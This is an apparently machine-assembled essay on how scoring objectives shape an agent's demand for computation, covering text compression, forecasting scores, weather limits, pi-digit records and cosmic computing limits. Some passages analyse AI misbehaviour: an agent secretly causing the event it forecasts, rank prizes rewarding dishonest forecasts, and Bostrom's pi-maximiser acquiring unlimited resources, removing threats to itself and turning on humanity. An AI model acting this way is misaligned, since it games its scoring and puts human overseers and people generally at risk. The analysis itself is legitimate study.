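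Nobody knows how much further the file can shrink. In 1950 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of written English at about one bit per character (Mahoney, *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*). The prize's organisers give his range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits. Tufazip needs 0.84 bits per character, and 0.6 would shrink the file to 75 megabytes. But Shannon based his estimate on how well people predict text, so it doesn't limit what a machine could do. The estimate is also for written English, while about a quarter of the file is tables, links and other markup.

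The Hutter Prize organisers suggest that the true minimum size could be a few kilobytes. If simple laws and starting conditions determine everything in the universe, a short program could in principle simulate it, find Wikipedia inside and print the file. This wouldn't work if quantum events are truly random. In any case, nobody could run the program, so the idea doesn't help entrants decide what to try next.

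The 50-hour limit makes it possible, in principle, to find the smallest allowed program. An agent could run every program shorter than the record for 50 hours and see which ones print the file. The number of programs to try has about 267 million digits.

### One word, one file or an endless stream

How much computation text prediction can use depends on whether the agent's score is an average, a total for one file, or a total that keeps growing. An average loss per word can't fall below the entropy of the text. On the 2026 fit, a model that is 0.25 above that floor needs 33 times as much computation to halve the gap, and would need an infinite amount to eliminate it.

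Each improvement in compressing a single file saves at least one bit, so the number of improvements is finite. After tufazip, at most 843 million are possible. An agent with unlimited computation that searches all programs will eventually make the last improvement, but without proof that it is the last, the agent will keep searching.

On an endless stream of text, a tiny improvement in prediction can be worth any finite amount of computation. Suppose a better model saves a thousandth of a bit per word, and training it uses resources that the agent values as much as saving a million bits. On a text of 100 million words, the model saves only 100,000 bits and isn't worth training. It breaks even at a billion words, and on an endless stream the saving eventually exceeds the value of any finite amount of training resources.

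Solomonoff's predictor can lose at most *K*(μ) bits in total by not knowing the source in advance, even on an endless stream. Real models don't appear to learn that fast. In the 2026 fit, the excess loss per token due to limited text falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. If a model learned at that rate while predicting a stream, its total excess would grow about 12-fold with every hundredfold increase in text, without limit. An agent scored on that total could always improve its score by finding a way to learn faster.

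## Forecasting events: a score limited by what can be known

Unlike a language model predicting the next word of a text, which can't look ahead, an agent forecasting an election or a storm can commission a poll or launch a weather balloon. What it learns may lower the best loss it can expect, whereas thinking harder about the same evidence only brings it closer to the limit set by that evidence. How much computation a forecaster can use therefore depends partly on how much it can find out.

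### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can always get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other statement gives a worse expected score. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks rain has a 70 per cent chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.3 for saying 100 per cent.

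The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, uses the square of that distance. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the expected score is

```
p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²  =  (q − p)² + p(1 − p)
```

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the squared term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so honestly reporting *p* gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score, which is the loss used for text, is log₂(1/*q*) if the event happens and log₂(1/(1 − *q*)) if it doesn't. It is also strictly proper, because wrong probabilities always add to the expected loss.

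Suppose an agent has to forecast whether a dock strike will begin by Friday. Given all the information it could obtain, the chance is 70 per cent, but its rough estimate so far is 60 per cent. Its expected Brier score is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22, and the best possible is 0.21. Further thought can therefore improve its expected score by at most 0.01, however much hardware it has.

The choice of score affects which errors are worth correcting. If an agent puts the chance of a rare disaster at 1 per cent when the right figure is 0.1 per cent, correcting this improves its expected Brier score by only 0.00008, less than a hundredth of what it could gain on the strike. Under the logarithmic score, correcting the disaster forecast gains 0.010 bits, about a third of the 0.031 bits available on the strike. An agent therefore has far more reason to study remote possibilities under the logarithmic score than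 under the Brier score.

### Calibration and resolution

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a low Brier score alone doesn't show how much a forecaster knows about individual cases. If 1 per cent of a city's houses catch fire in a decade, someone who gives every house a 1 per cent chance scores 0.0099 without knowing anything about any of them. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate the components. It groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares how often the events in each group happened:

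```
mean Brier score  =  calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error =  average of (forecast − group frequency)²
resolution        =  average of (group frequency − overall frequency)²
uncertainty       =  overall frequency × (1 − overall frequency)
```

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events an 80 per cent chance and another 50 a 20 per cent chance. In the first group 35 events happen, and in the second 15 do. Half of the 100 events happen, so the uncertainty is 0.25. The calibration error is 0.01, because both forecasts are off by ten percentage points, and the resolution is 0.04. The mean score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

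The forecaster can remove the calibration error by saying 70 percent instead of 80 and 30 percent instead of 20, which takes almost no computation once there is a track record. That lowers the score to 0.21. Lowering it further requires better resolution, which means better distinguishing the events that will happen from those that won't.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages several runs of a language model with access to news searches. Its forecasts were too close to 50 per cent, and a fixed formula that moved them further from 50 per cent improved the score more than averaging ten runs had.

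### Thinking harder and finding out more

Suppose the 70 per cent chance of a strike reflects only the evidence the agent already has, and a survey of union members would raise it to 95 per cent or lower it to 45, with equal probability. After the survey, the best expected Brier score is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.1475. That is 0.0625 better than before, while perfecting the analysis of the old evidence gained only 0.01. In general, new evidence improves the best expected score by the variance of the probabilities it could lead to. An agent that already analyses its evidence well may therefore benefit more from surveys and sensors than from extra processors.

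Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, separated the two by recording evidence before the events happened. Every two days in the second half of September 2026, they saved what four commercial search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the saved results to four language models in order. Without any search results, all four models did worse than a forecaster who always says 50 per cent. With the results, the models scored between 0.217 and 0.244 on the last forecast before each event, while the market price scored 0.176 (lower is better). The average of the models was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution.

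Some of that gap came from poor reasoning. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when limits allowed at most 226. All the models read about the limits, yet three put the chance between 43 and 60 per cent, while the market probability was 6 per cent. In other cases, the models lacked evidence. For one new album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000. The market probability of sales above 50,000 was 99 per cent, and the album sold 61,000.

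When the models' forecasts were much worse than the market's, another language model assessed why. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had missed as to information they had misread. The assessing model had access to the outcomes, so it may have found the decisive facts more easily than any forecaster could have beforehand.

An accidental leak gives more direct evidence. Tao and colleagues repeated some searches after 60 of the questions had been settled, and asked one search service to return only earlier pages. The service's date filter let through pages that revealed outcomes, and the same model's score improved from 0.224 to 0.137.

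Computation and information are harder to separate when the agent does its own searching. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed three months of news to AI agents and asked them to predict the outcomes of 330 events. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right about 24.8 per cent of them when it received each day's news and 17.9 per cent when it received no new articles. When it was asked each question separately on the day before the answer was due, it was right 31.2 per cent of the time. It had no later news than in the daily replay, so this gain of 6.4 percentage points came from using the available news better. Searching freely also produced twice as many correct answers as a single search for the question's title.

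The news archive already contained the useful articles, but the agent needed computation to find them. Computation can therefore substitute for new observations as long as someone has already recorded the missing fact.

### Where more computation stops helping

The easiest way to use more computation is to run the same model several times and average its forecasts. If *v* is the variance of individual runs around their long-run average, and the runs vary independently, then

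```
expected Brier score with n runs  =  score of the long-run average + v/n
```

Averaging ten runs removes 90 per cent of the loss due to random variation, and adding more runs can gain at most a ninth as much as going from one to ten. *AIA Forecaster* found this pattern on 1,610 questions, with the score improving sharply between one and five runs and modestly between five and 15. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also reports that the median of five runs generally beats a single run. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 0.0100, so by the formula more runs could improve it by at most another 0.0011. Averaging can't remove an error that every run shares, such as missing the same fact.

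Longer reasoning also reaches a limit. Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at all five of its reasoning settings, and accuracy rose up to the second-highest setting but no further. In the ForecastGym experiment, a model that reread all the earlier evidence at each step used twice as much input as one that kept short notes, and did no better.

Using extra computation to search can still help at this stage. In *AIA Forecaster*, a supervising model that reasoned about ten forecasts produced a worse forecast than their plain average. A supervisor that also searched for facts to resolve disagreements between the forecasts did slightly better than the average.

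The rows in the next table use different sets of questions, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Change | Source | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs instead of using one | *AIA Forecaster* | 0.118 | 0.114 |
| Correct that average with a fixed formula | *AIA Forecaster* | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Average ten runs instead of using one | *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* | 0.152 | 0.142 |
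| Use the best of four models instead of the worst | Tao and colleagues | 0.244 | 0.217 |
| Use the best of four search services instead of the worst | Tao and colleagues | 0.255 | 0.212 |
| Allow searching | *AIA Forecaster* | 0.361 | 0.100 |

The last row covers only 64 questions, but the difference is very large. Newer models may keep improving for longer as they reason, so the point at which GPT-5.5 levelled off is not a general limit.

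### How far ahead weather is predictable

Weather forecasts have this kind of limit because they start from measurements of the atmosphere, which always contain errors, and the errors grow as the model steps forward in time. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model doubled about every five days. At that rate, if the starting error is an eighth of the size that makes a forecast useless, the forecast lasts for three doublings, or about 15 days. Halving the starting error would add about five more days.

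That calculation sets no final limit, because each halving of the measurement error would add another five days. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that very small errors grow much faster than large ones, so each halving adds less time than the one before. If the first halving adds five days, the second two and a half, and so on, the total gain stays below ten days no matter how many halvings follow. Under these assumptions, even almost perfect measurements would not let us predict the weather a month ahead.

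Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, review later estimates and add one of their own:

| Basis of the estimate | Limit of useful forecasts |
|---|---|
| Error growth in the 1966 model | about 14 days |
| Modern forecasts for middle latitudes with starting errors cut to a tenth | about 15 days |
| Detailed simulations, middle latitudes | 17 days |
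| Detailed simulations, tropics | more than 20 days |
| Averages of many forecasts | up to about 23 days |
| Starting conditions fitted in hindsight | about 33 days |

For the last estimate, Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a weather model that learned from past data. For days in 2020, they adjusted the recorded starting conditions until the model's forecast matched the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts were as accurate after 15 days as ordinary ones after five. Each adjustment took about four hours on one graphics chip, but it required knowing the weather the model was supposed to predict. Nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in time for a real forecast. In a second weather model, the same adjustments reduced errors by at most 21 per cent, compared with 86 per cent at ten days in GraphCast. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from compensating for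 GraphCast's faults.

More training data doesn't remove the underlying problem. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) notes that a good model must reproduce the atmosphere's chaos, but that this chaos, combined with noisy measurements, soon destroys the link between today's weather and the later weather the model is learning to predict.

Forecasts can still improve within this limit. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reported that its model's three-day cyclone forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. The company equates the extra day with about a decade of progress at the previous rate. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip, using data 100 times coarser than traditional models use. The improvement therefore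 came from learning more from past observations, not from a more detailed calculation for each storm.

Google DeepMind uses the model's speed to generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm, up from 50 in 2025. If the model gives a storm a 2 per cent chance of suddenly strengthening, a set of 50 scenarios will miss this 36 per cent of the time, while a set of 1,000 will almost certainly include about 20 examples. More scenarios make the model's estimate more precise, but they can't correct a mistaken model or a bad measurement.

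The US National Hurricane Center now uses several AI models. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, warns in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP report on eNCA, 2026) that an individual model's predictions can change wildly from one run to the next. Human specialists decide which models to trust, using live data from aircraft and satellites to judge a storm's current structure.

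### AI systems against professional forecasters

Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question, which means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. In spring 2026 the lead was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points from May to August. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

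The bots' team was the ten bots that had done best on other questions. Adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. Wilson found that four of the professionals individually beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records.

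Equal scores don't show that either team has reached the ceiling, because both may miss the same facts. The ForecastGym results suggest room for improvement, since the market had about twice the models' resolution on the same questions. But that experiment used simple agents that couldn't run their own searches, so the best bots on Metaculus may be closer to the ceiling.

An agent can't easily tell from its results whether it has reached the ceiling. Suppose two agents forecast 50 events that each have a 70 per cent chance, and one always says 70 per cent while the other always says 60. The agent that says 60 still gets the better score 22 per cent of the time. But on any single question, an agent can stop once the outcome is known, because more thought can't change its score.

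### Changing the event instead

The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that the forecaster can't affect the event. If the agent forecasting the dock strike could secretly cause the strike, it could forecast 100 per cent and score a perfect zero. This would improve on the best honest forecast by 0.21, which is 21 times what the agent could gain from all further thought. The limit on what an agent can gain by thinking therefore doesn't apply to what it can gain by influencing the event.

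A public forecast can change an event even if the forecaster does nothing else. Suppose depositors read an agent's forecast of whether their bank will fail. If the forecast is 0 per cent, the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If it is 100 per cent, so many people withdraw their money that the chance is 90 per cent, and the chance rises evenly in between. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 50 per cent, but it has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the worst available. Forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent both have an expected score of 0.1, although the bank usually fails after a forecast of 100 per cent and usually survives after a forecast of 0.

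Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by replaying past events, which an agent can't change. For future events, the organisers could keep forecasts secret until the outcome is known, but that wouldn't stop an agent that could influence the outcome in other ways.

### Beating other forecasters

Competition doesn't always increase the demand for computation. If an agent's reward is the difference between its Brier score and a rival's, improving its own score by 0.01 raises its reward by 0.01 whatever the rival does, so it should stop computing at the same point as it would without a rival.

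A prize for finishing first is different, because a tiny advantage can decide who gets it. Suppose two agents forecast 1,000 events that each have a 70 per cent chance. One always says 70 per cent and the other 69, so their expected Brier scores differ by 0.0001. The more accurate agent still wins more than 60 per cent of the time. If the prize is worth 100 points, the less accurate agent would gain more than ten points on average by matching the other's accuracy, even though its forecasts are already almost perfect.

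Each agent's use of computation also gives its rival a reason to use more. Suppose an agent's chance of winning a 100-point prize equals its share of the two agents' total computation, and each unit it uses deducts one point from its score. If one agent uses a single unit, the other does best with nine. The first agent's best response is then 21, the second's is about 25, and both eventually settle at 25. Each wins half the time, as it would have if both had used one unit. If each unit deducted only a hundredth of a point, they would settle at 2,500 units each, and if units deducted nothing, neither agent would have a reason to stop.

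Luck weakens this pressure in short contests. The Metaculus Cup, a tournament for people and AI systems, has only about 50 questions per season, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) attributes much of any result in the tournament to luck. Agents have less reason to use more computation for a small improvement when it barely changes their odds of winning.

Prizes for rank can also make honest forecasting a poor strategy. Suppose ten agents all believe that an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and the one with the best score wins a prize. If all ten say 70 per cent, each has a one in ten chance of winning the tie-break. If one says 71 per cent instead, it wins outright if the event happens, so its chance of winning rises to 70 per cent. The change takes no computation and makes its forecast slightly worse.

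In practice, competing agents don't always respond to such incentives. Goel and colleagues let three copies of a model see the group's combined forecast and told them their score would depend on beating it. Their forecasts became more alike over time, while those of copies that ran alone became less alike. Accuracy was about the same in both cases.

Prediction markets reward traders for knowing something that the price doesn't yet reflect. Tao and colleagues simulated buying whichever side a model favoured whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points. Selling at the next update, two days later, lost money for all four models. But a forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still add useful information. On a set of heavily traded questions, the system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, where lower is better, but a weighted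 average of their forecasts scored 0.106.

A trader who knows how to use such information can profit from it only until the price adjusts. The trader then has to find something else that rivals have missed, or get the next piece of news before they do. Faster computers and more searches can therefore remain worth buying even when they no longer make the trader's forecasts noticeably more accurate.

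## Computing the digits of π: a goal that counts output

Some objectives count output, which has no maximum, unlike a forecaster's score. Suppose an agent earns one point for each correct digit of π, in order from the first. The digits never end or settle into a repeating pattern, so the agent can always earn another point, and the trillionth digit is worth as much as the second.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses this goal to argue that a harmless-sounding aim can be dangerous. An AI that cared only about calculating decimals of π would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself. If it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would stop cooperating. The argument assumes that more resources keep producing more digits, and the history of π records gives some idea of how many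 more.

### How people compute the digits

Record programs normally use a series that the brothers David and Gregory Chudnovsky published in 1988:

```
1/π = 12 · Σ (−1)^k · (6k)! · (13591409 + 545140134k) / ((3k)! · (k!)³ · 640320^(3k + 3/2))
```

The sum runs over *k* = 0, 1, 2, ..., and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The first term alone gives π to 13 decimal places, and each further term adds about 14 digits. Calculating 314 trillion digits, the current record, takes about 22 trillion terms.

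The program combines the terms into one fraction, which requires multiplying numbers with trillions of digits. The method taught in school takes 10^24 small multiplications to multiply two trillion-digit numbers. Fast multiplication avoids most of them by treating each number as a formula. For example, 12 × 13 becomes (*x* + 2)(*x* + 3), where *x* stands for 10. When *x* is 0, 1 and −1, the products are 6, 12 and 2. The only quadratic that fits these values is *x*² + 5*x* + 6, which equals 156 when *x* is 10. This takes three small multiplications instead of four. For very long numbers, well-chosen values of *x* make the total work grow only slightly faster than the number of digits.

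The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, says the time to compute *n* digits of π is proportional to *n*(log *n*)³. Ten billion digits should therefore take 13.7 times as long as one billion. Alexander Yee wrote y-cruncher, the program behind the recent records. Yee's benchmarks in *y-cruncher* list 16.8 seconds for a billion digits on one desktop processor and 219 seconds for ten billion, which is 13 times as long.

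By the same formula, the average digit takes about four times as much computation at the current record as at a billion digits. At 10^30 digits, it would take nine times as much as at the current record. The return curve is therefore almost a straight line, bending very slightly as each digit takes more computation.

Checking a record takes much less time than computing it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a formula that gives base-16 digits of π from any chosen position without computing the earlier ones. According to Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher*, anyone claiming a π record has to show that the last base-16 digits of the main calculation match those from such a formula. y-cruncher is built so that an error anywhere should corrupt the last digits, and it checks the conversion to decimal separately. For a record of 300 trillion digits, the main run took 225 days and the check with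 the formula took about six hours. The formula can't replace the main calculation because each use yields only a few digits.

### The record

On 18 November 2025, the hardware review site StorageReview finished computing 314 trillion digits of π. It used a single Dell server with two 192-core processors, 1.5 terabytes of memory and 40 solid-state drives. The run lasted 110 days without interruption and used 4,305 kilowatt-hours. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost $517, or about a dollar for every 600 billion digits. Yee's list still showed this as the record in late October 2026.

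| Completed | Digits | Running time | Digits per day | Disk space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 12.1 trillion | 94 days | 0.13 trillion | 66 TB used |
| March 2022 | 100 trillion | 158 days | 0.63 trillion | 663 TB installed |
| April 2025 | 300 trillion | 225 days | 1.3 trillion | 2,000 TB installed |
| November 2025 | 314 trillion | 110 days | 2.9 trillion | 1,606 TB used |

The run in the third row, by Linus Media Group and the memory maker KIOXIA, took 225 days, about 50 of which were downtime. StorageReview estimates that it used 33,600 kilowatt-hours, nearly eight times as much as StorageReview's own run. The estimate comes from a competitor, but a cluster of machines with shared storage would probably use more electricity than one server.

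In practice, the first bottleneck is storage. Yee and Kondo write in *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* that they decided against attempting 20 trillion digits in 2013 because of the disk space it would need. Their run used about 5.5 bytes of disk per digit and StorageReview's used 5.1, so the space needed is roughly proportional to the number of digits. The data also has to move between the drives and the processors. StorageReview's server read and wrote 275,000 terabytes, nearly 900 bytes for each digit, and the site attributes its record to the storage system.

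This limit is rising quickly. *Kioxia and Dell squeeze 157PB of flash storage* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a single rack with 640 drives that hold 157,000 terabytes. That is enough to compute about 31 quadrillion digits, nearly 100 times the record. The calculation would take about 42 years at the speed of StorageReview's run, or a little over two if the speed rose in proportion to the number of drives.

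### When the next digit costs too much

Because the computation needed per digit rises so slowly, a small change in how much an agent values a digit greatly changes when it should stop. Suppose an agent considers each digit worth twice the computation that the last digit of the current record required. By the running-time formula, it should continue to about 7,500 times as many digits as the record, using about 15,000 times as much computation. If it considers each digit worth ten times that computation, it should continue to about 5 × 10^31 digits.

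These figures assume a constant price per unit of computation. Someone who tried to buy 7,500 times as many drives would soon exhaust the supply and push up the price, and would probably stop much earlier. Bostrom argues that self-copying machines could collect matter from much of the observable universe for little more than the cost of building and launching the first one, so his agent might not face that problem.

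### The first trillion digits

If the agent has to compute only the first trillion digits, its return curve is the same up to a trillion and flat afterwards. StorageReview's server would need about five terabytes of disk and, by the running-time formula, less than five hours. The agent could then use the check in base 16 to confirm that it had finished, though it could still keep rechecking, like the paperclip maker described earlier.

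People competing for the π record also have a quota, one digit more than the previous record. StorageReview exceeded it by 14 trillion digits, less than 5 per cent. Each new record raises the quota, so the records can continue indefinitely even though every competitor has a definite target.

A quota limits the demand for computation only if the agent can reach it. An agent told to find the first 10^100 digits of π would behave much like one told to find as many as possible, because the observable universe is probably too small for the task.

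### The last limit

Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* how much computation all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how many elementary operations it can perform per second. The limit for a kilogram of matter is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second if all its mass is counted as energy. From the total matter and time available, Lloyd calculates a maximum of 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. He estimates that all the world's computers performed at most 10^31 operations in the two years before he wrote.

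Storage, which stopped Yee and Kondo at 12.1 trillion digits of π, would probably also stop an agent that had the whole universe to compute with. Even if each digit took a trillion operations, 10^120 operations would be enough for 10^108 digits. But 10^90 bits of memory can hold at most about 3 × 10^89 digits, because a decimal digit takes up at least 3.3 bits. The record run needed about 41 bits of working space per digit, which would reduce the total to about 2 × 10^88.

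Lloyd also gives a figure of 10^120 bits if gravity can store information, but he cautions that an accurate estimate would need a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has. His estimates describe the past, whereas a future agent would have more time but less matter, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

### Waiting for faster computers

An agent without a deadline may get more digits by starting later. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out in 1999 when this pays. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take *N* months on today's hardware, the wait that gives the earliest finish is

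```
best wait = T · ln(N/T),   where T = 18/ln 2 ≈ 26 months
```

A calculation shorter than 26 months should start immediately, because the formula gives a negative wait. The 42-year calculation above should start after about 6.4 years, run for 26 months on the new hardware, and finish after 8.6 years in total. Yee's rough estimate for π is similar. He thinks runs longer than two or three years would finish sooner if people waited for better hardware, mainly because storage keeps improving.

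An agent with a quota of a trillion digits should therefore begin today, but one that wants as many digits as possible may never begin. Suppose it can buy hardware only once, with a fixed budget. If waiting another 18 months always doubles what the money buys, the agent always does better to wait, and it never computes a digit. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". A deadline or an end to the improvement would resolve it. *Simulations* (2012) points out that Moore's law, the rule behind such doublings, is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

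### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues were asking why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Their answer, the *aestivation hypothesis*, is that advanced civilisations may have gathered resources and then gone dormant until the universe is colder. (Aestivation is the summer equivalent of hibernation.)

The argument starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its steps in reverse after recording the answer, but it still has to erase some bits to correct errors and make room for new results. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and is cooling as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a final temperature around 10^30 times lower, and each unit of energy will then allow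 about 10^30 times as many erasures. Since the cooling ends there, an agent has no reason to postpone its computing forever. On these figures, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy at that time, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

An agent that has to store its digits would gain much less from the cold. Sandberg and colleagues put the practical memory capacity of a supercluster of galaxies at about 10^69 bits, because matter comes in atoms. If the agent used half of the supercluster's matter as memory and converted the other half to energy today, it would have enough energy for about 30 trillion erasures per bit of memory. That should be far more than it needs to compute the digits, so it would run out of memory first, as in Lloyd's universe, and the extra energy efficiency would mostly go unused.

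Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, raise a more general objection to the argument for waiting. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer, and something else has to absorb it. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the background radiation absorbs it, which is why the radiation's temperature matters in their argument. But the universe contains many other things that can absorb entropy, such as any two objects at different temperatures. An engine that runs on the heat flowing from the hotter object to the colder one can power erasures until their temperatures are equal. The number of erasures depends on how much more entropy the two objects can absorb, not on the temperature of the background radiation.

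Waiting therefore gains a civilisation nothing until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. After that, it has to send entropy into the background radiation, so it is better off waiting for the radiation to cool. Bennett and colleagues add that their model leaves out some features of the real universe, so even this reason to wait might disappear.

The reply seems right about the physics, but the two sides disagree only about when an agent should compute. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation to expand first and then wait. Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling gives it a further reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even otherwise useless matter. An agent that counts digits of π would have reason to expand early on either account, even if it planned to do most of the calculation later.

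## How price, deadlines and the shape of returns set the demand

An agent that counts digits of π could use all the matter it can reach, but it stops if the next digit costs more than it is worth. An agent whose score has a ceiling may keep buying computation long after its score gets close to that ceiling. How much computation each agent uses depends on the price and on how quickly the returns shrink. For simple return curves, a short formula gives the amount.

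### Four curves and their formulas

Let *S*(*x*) be the expected score after *x* units of computation, *V* the value of one point of score, and *c* the price of a unit. The agent chooses the *x* that maximises

```
V · S(x) − c · x
```

If each unit adds less than the one before, the agent should stop when the next unit adds as much value as it costs. Suppose each unit closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so that *S* = 1 − e^(−*kx*). The next unit then adds about *Vk*e^(−*kx*), which equals *c* when *x* = (1/*k*) ln(*Vk*/*c*). The same reasoning gives the next two rows of the table. Scores in the first two rows cannot exceed 1, so *V* is the value of a full score.

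| Return curve | *S*(*x*) | Best amount | If the price falls a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approach to a ceiling | 1 − e^(−*kx*) | (1/*k*) ln(*Vk*/*c*) | 6.9/*k* more units |
| Slow approach to a ceiling | 1 − *x*^(−α) | (α*V*/*c*)^(1/(1+α)) | about 400 times as many, if α = 0.15 |
| Logarithmic growth | ln *x* | *V*/*c* | 1,000 times as many |
| Linear growth | *x* | nothing if *c* > *V*, everything if *c* < *V* | no change, or from nothing to everything |

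With *V* = 100, *k* = 0.1 and α = 0.15, the first three agents buy these amounts:

| Price per unit | Quick approach | Slow approach | Logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 92 | 4,300 | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 161 | 1.7 million | 100 million |

At the highest price, the agent on the slow curve buys less than half as much computation as the one on the quick curve. At the lowest price, it buys more than 10,000 times as much and is still 12 per cent short of its ceiling. An agent that slowly approaches a bounded score can therefore buy almost as much computation as one whose score is unbounded. As α gets smaller, the exponent in the second formula approaches 1, so demand responds to price almost as it does under logarithmic growth.

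Rechecking a proof follows the quick curve, so in the earlier example a thousandfold fall in price adds only three checks. Averaging forecasts follows a slow curve with α = 1, so the same fall justifies about 32 times as many runs. For text prediction, where the fits gave an α of 0.15 to 0.20, it justifies 320 to 400 times as much training. Large collections of problems that vary widely in difficulty give logarithmic returns, and computing digits of π gives close to linear returns. Searches for six-state busy beavers and sphere arrangements fit none of these four shapes, because their records improve in unpredictable jumps.

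An agent also uses less computation if it can tell when it has finished. If the quick curve gives the probability of having found a proof, an agent that must order its computation in advance buys 92 units at a price of 0.001. An agent that can stop when it finds the proof uses only about ten on average, however far the price falls.

### What the next computation is worth

An agent rarely knows its whole return curve, so it has to decide step by step whether to keep computing. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that it should stop and act when no computation has a positive value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved.

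Suppose an agent must choose between two strategies in a game where a win is worth one point. The first strategy wins half the time. The second wins either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the agent considers both equally likely. The agent can simulate the second strategy before choosing, but it loses 0.005 points for each simulation. Each simulated win doubles the odds that the second strategy is better, and each loss halves them. The agent does best to stop when the numbers of wins and losses differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average.

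A general argument limits how long such an agent should think. Let *M* be what it expects from acting immediately, *P* what it would expect if it first learned everything relevant, and *N* the number of steps it takes. Thinking has to leave it at least as well off as acting immediately, and no amount of thinking can do better than perfect information:

```
M  ≤  E[value of final decision] − c · E[N]  ≤  P − c · E[N]
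so    E[N] ≤ (P − M) / c
```

The difference *P* − *M* is the *value of perfect information*. In the game, learning the second strategy's true win rate would help half the time, by one-sixth of a point, so it is worth 1/12 of a point. Each simulation deducts 0.005 points, so the agent should run at most 17 on average.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) states this bound as a theorem and adds that the best policy stops with probability one. The bound limits only the average number of steps, and in the game no fixed number is certain to be enough. Two successive simulations cancel out with probability 4/9 (the paper gives 1/3, apparently by mistake), so about one run in 3,300 is still level after 20 simulations.

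Some problems have a fixed limit on useful computation. Hay and colleagues prove that if the second strategy's win rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent should never run more than 1/(4*c) − 3 simulations, which is 47 at this price. After that many, one more result would change the agent's estimate too little to be worth the price.

Stopping just because the next step has no value by itself can be a mistake. After one simulated loss, a win would only bring the agent back to even odds, so a rule that looks one step ahead stops there. But continuing is worth 0.009 points on average, because several wins in a row could change the decision. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy continues whenever the one-step rule does, so the rule can err only by stopping too soon.

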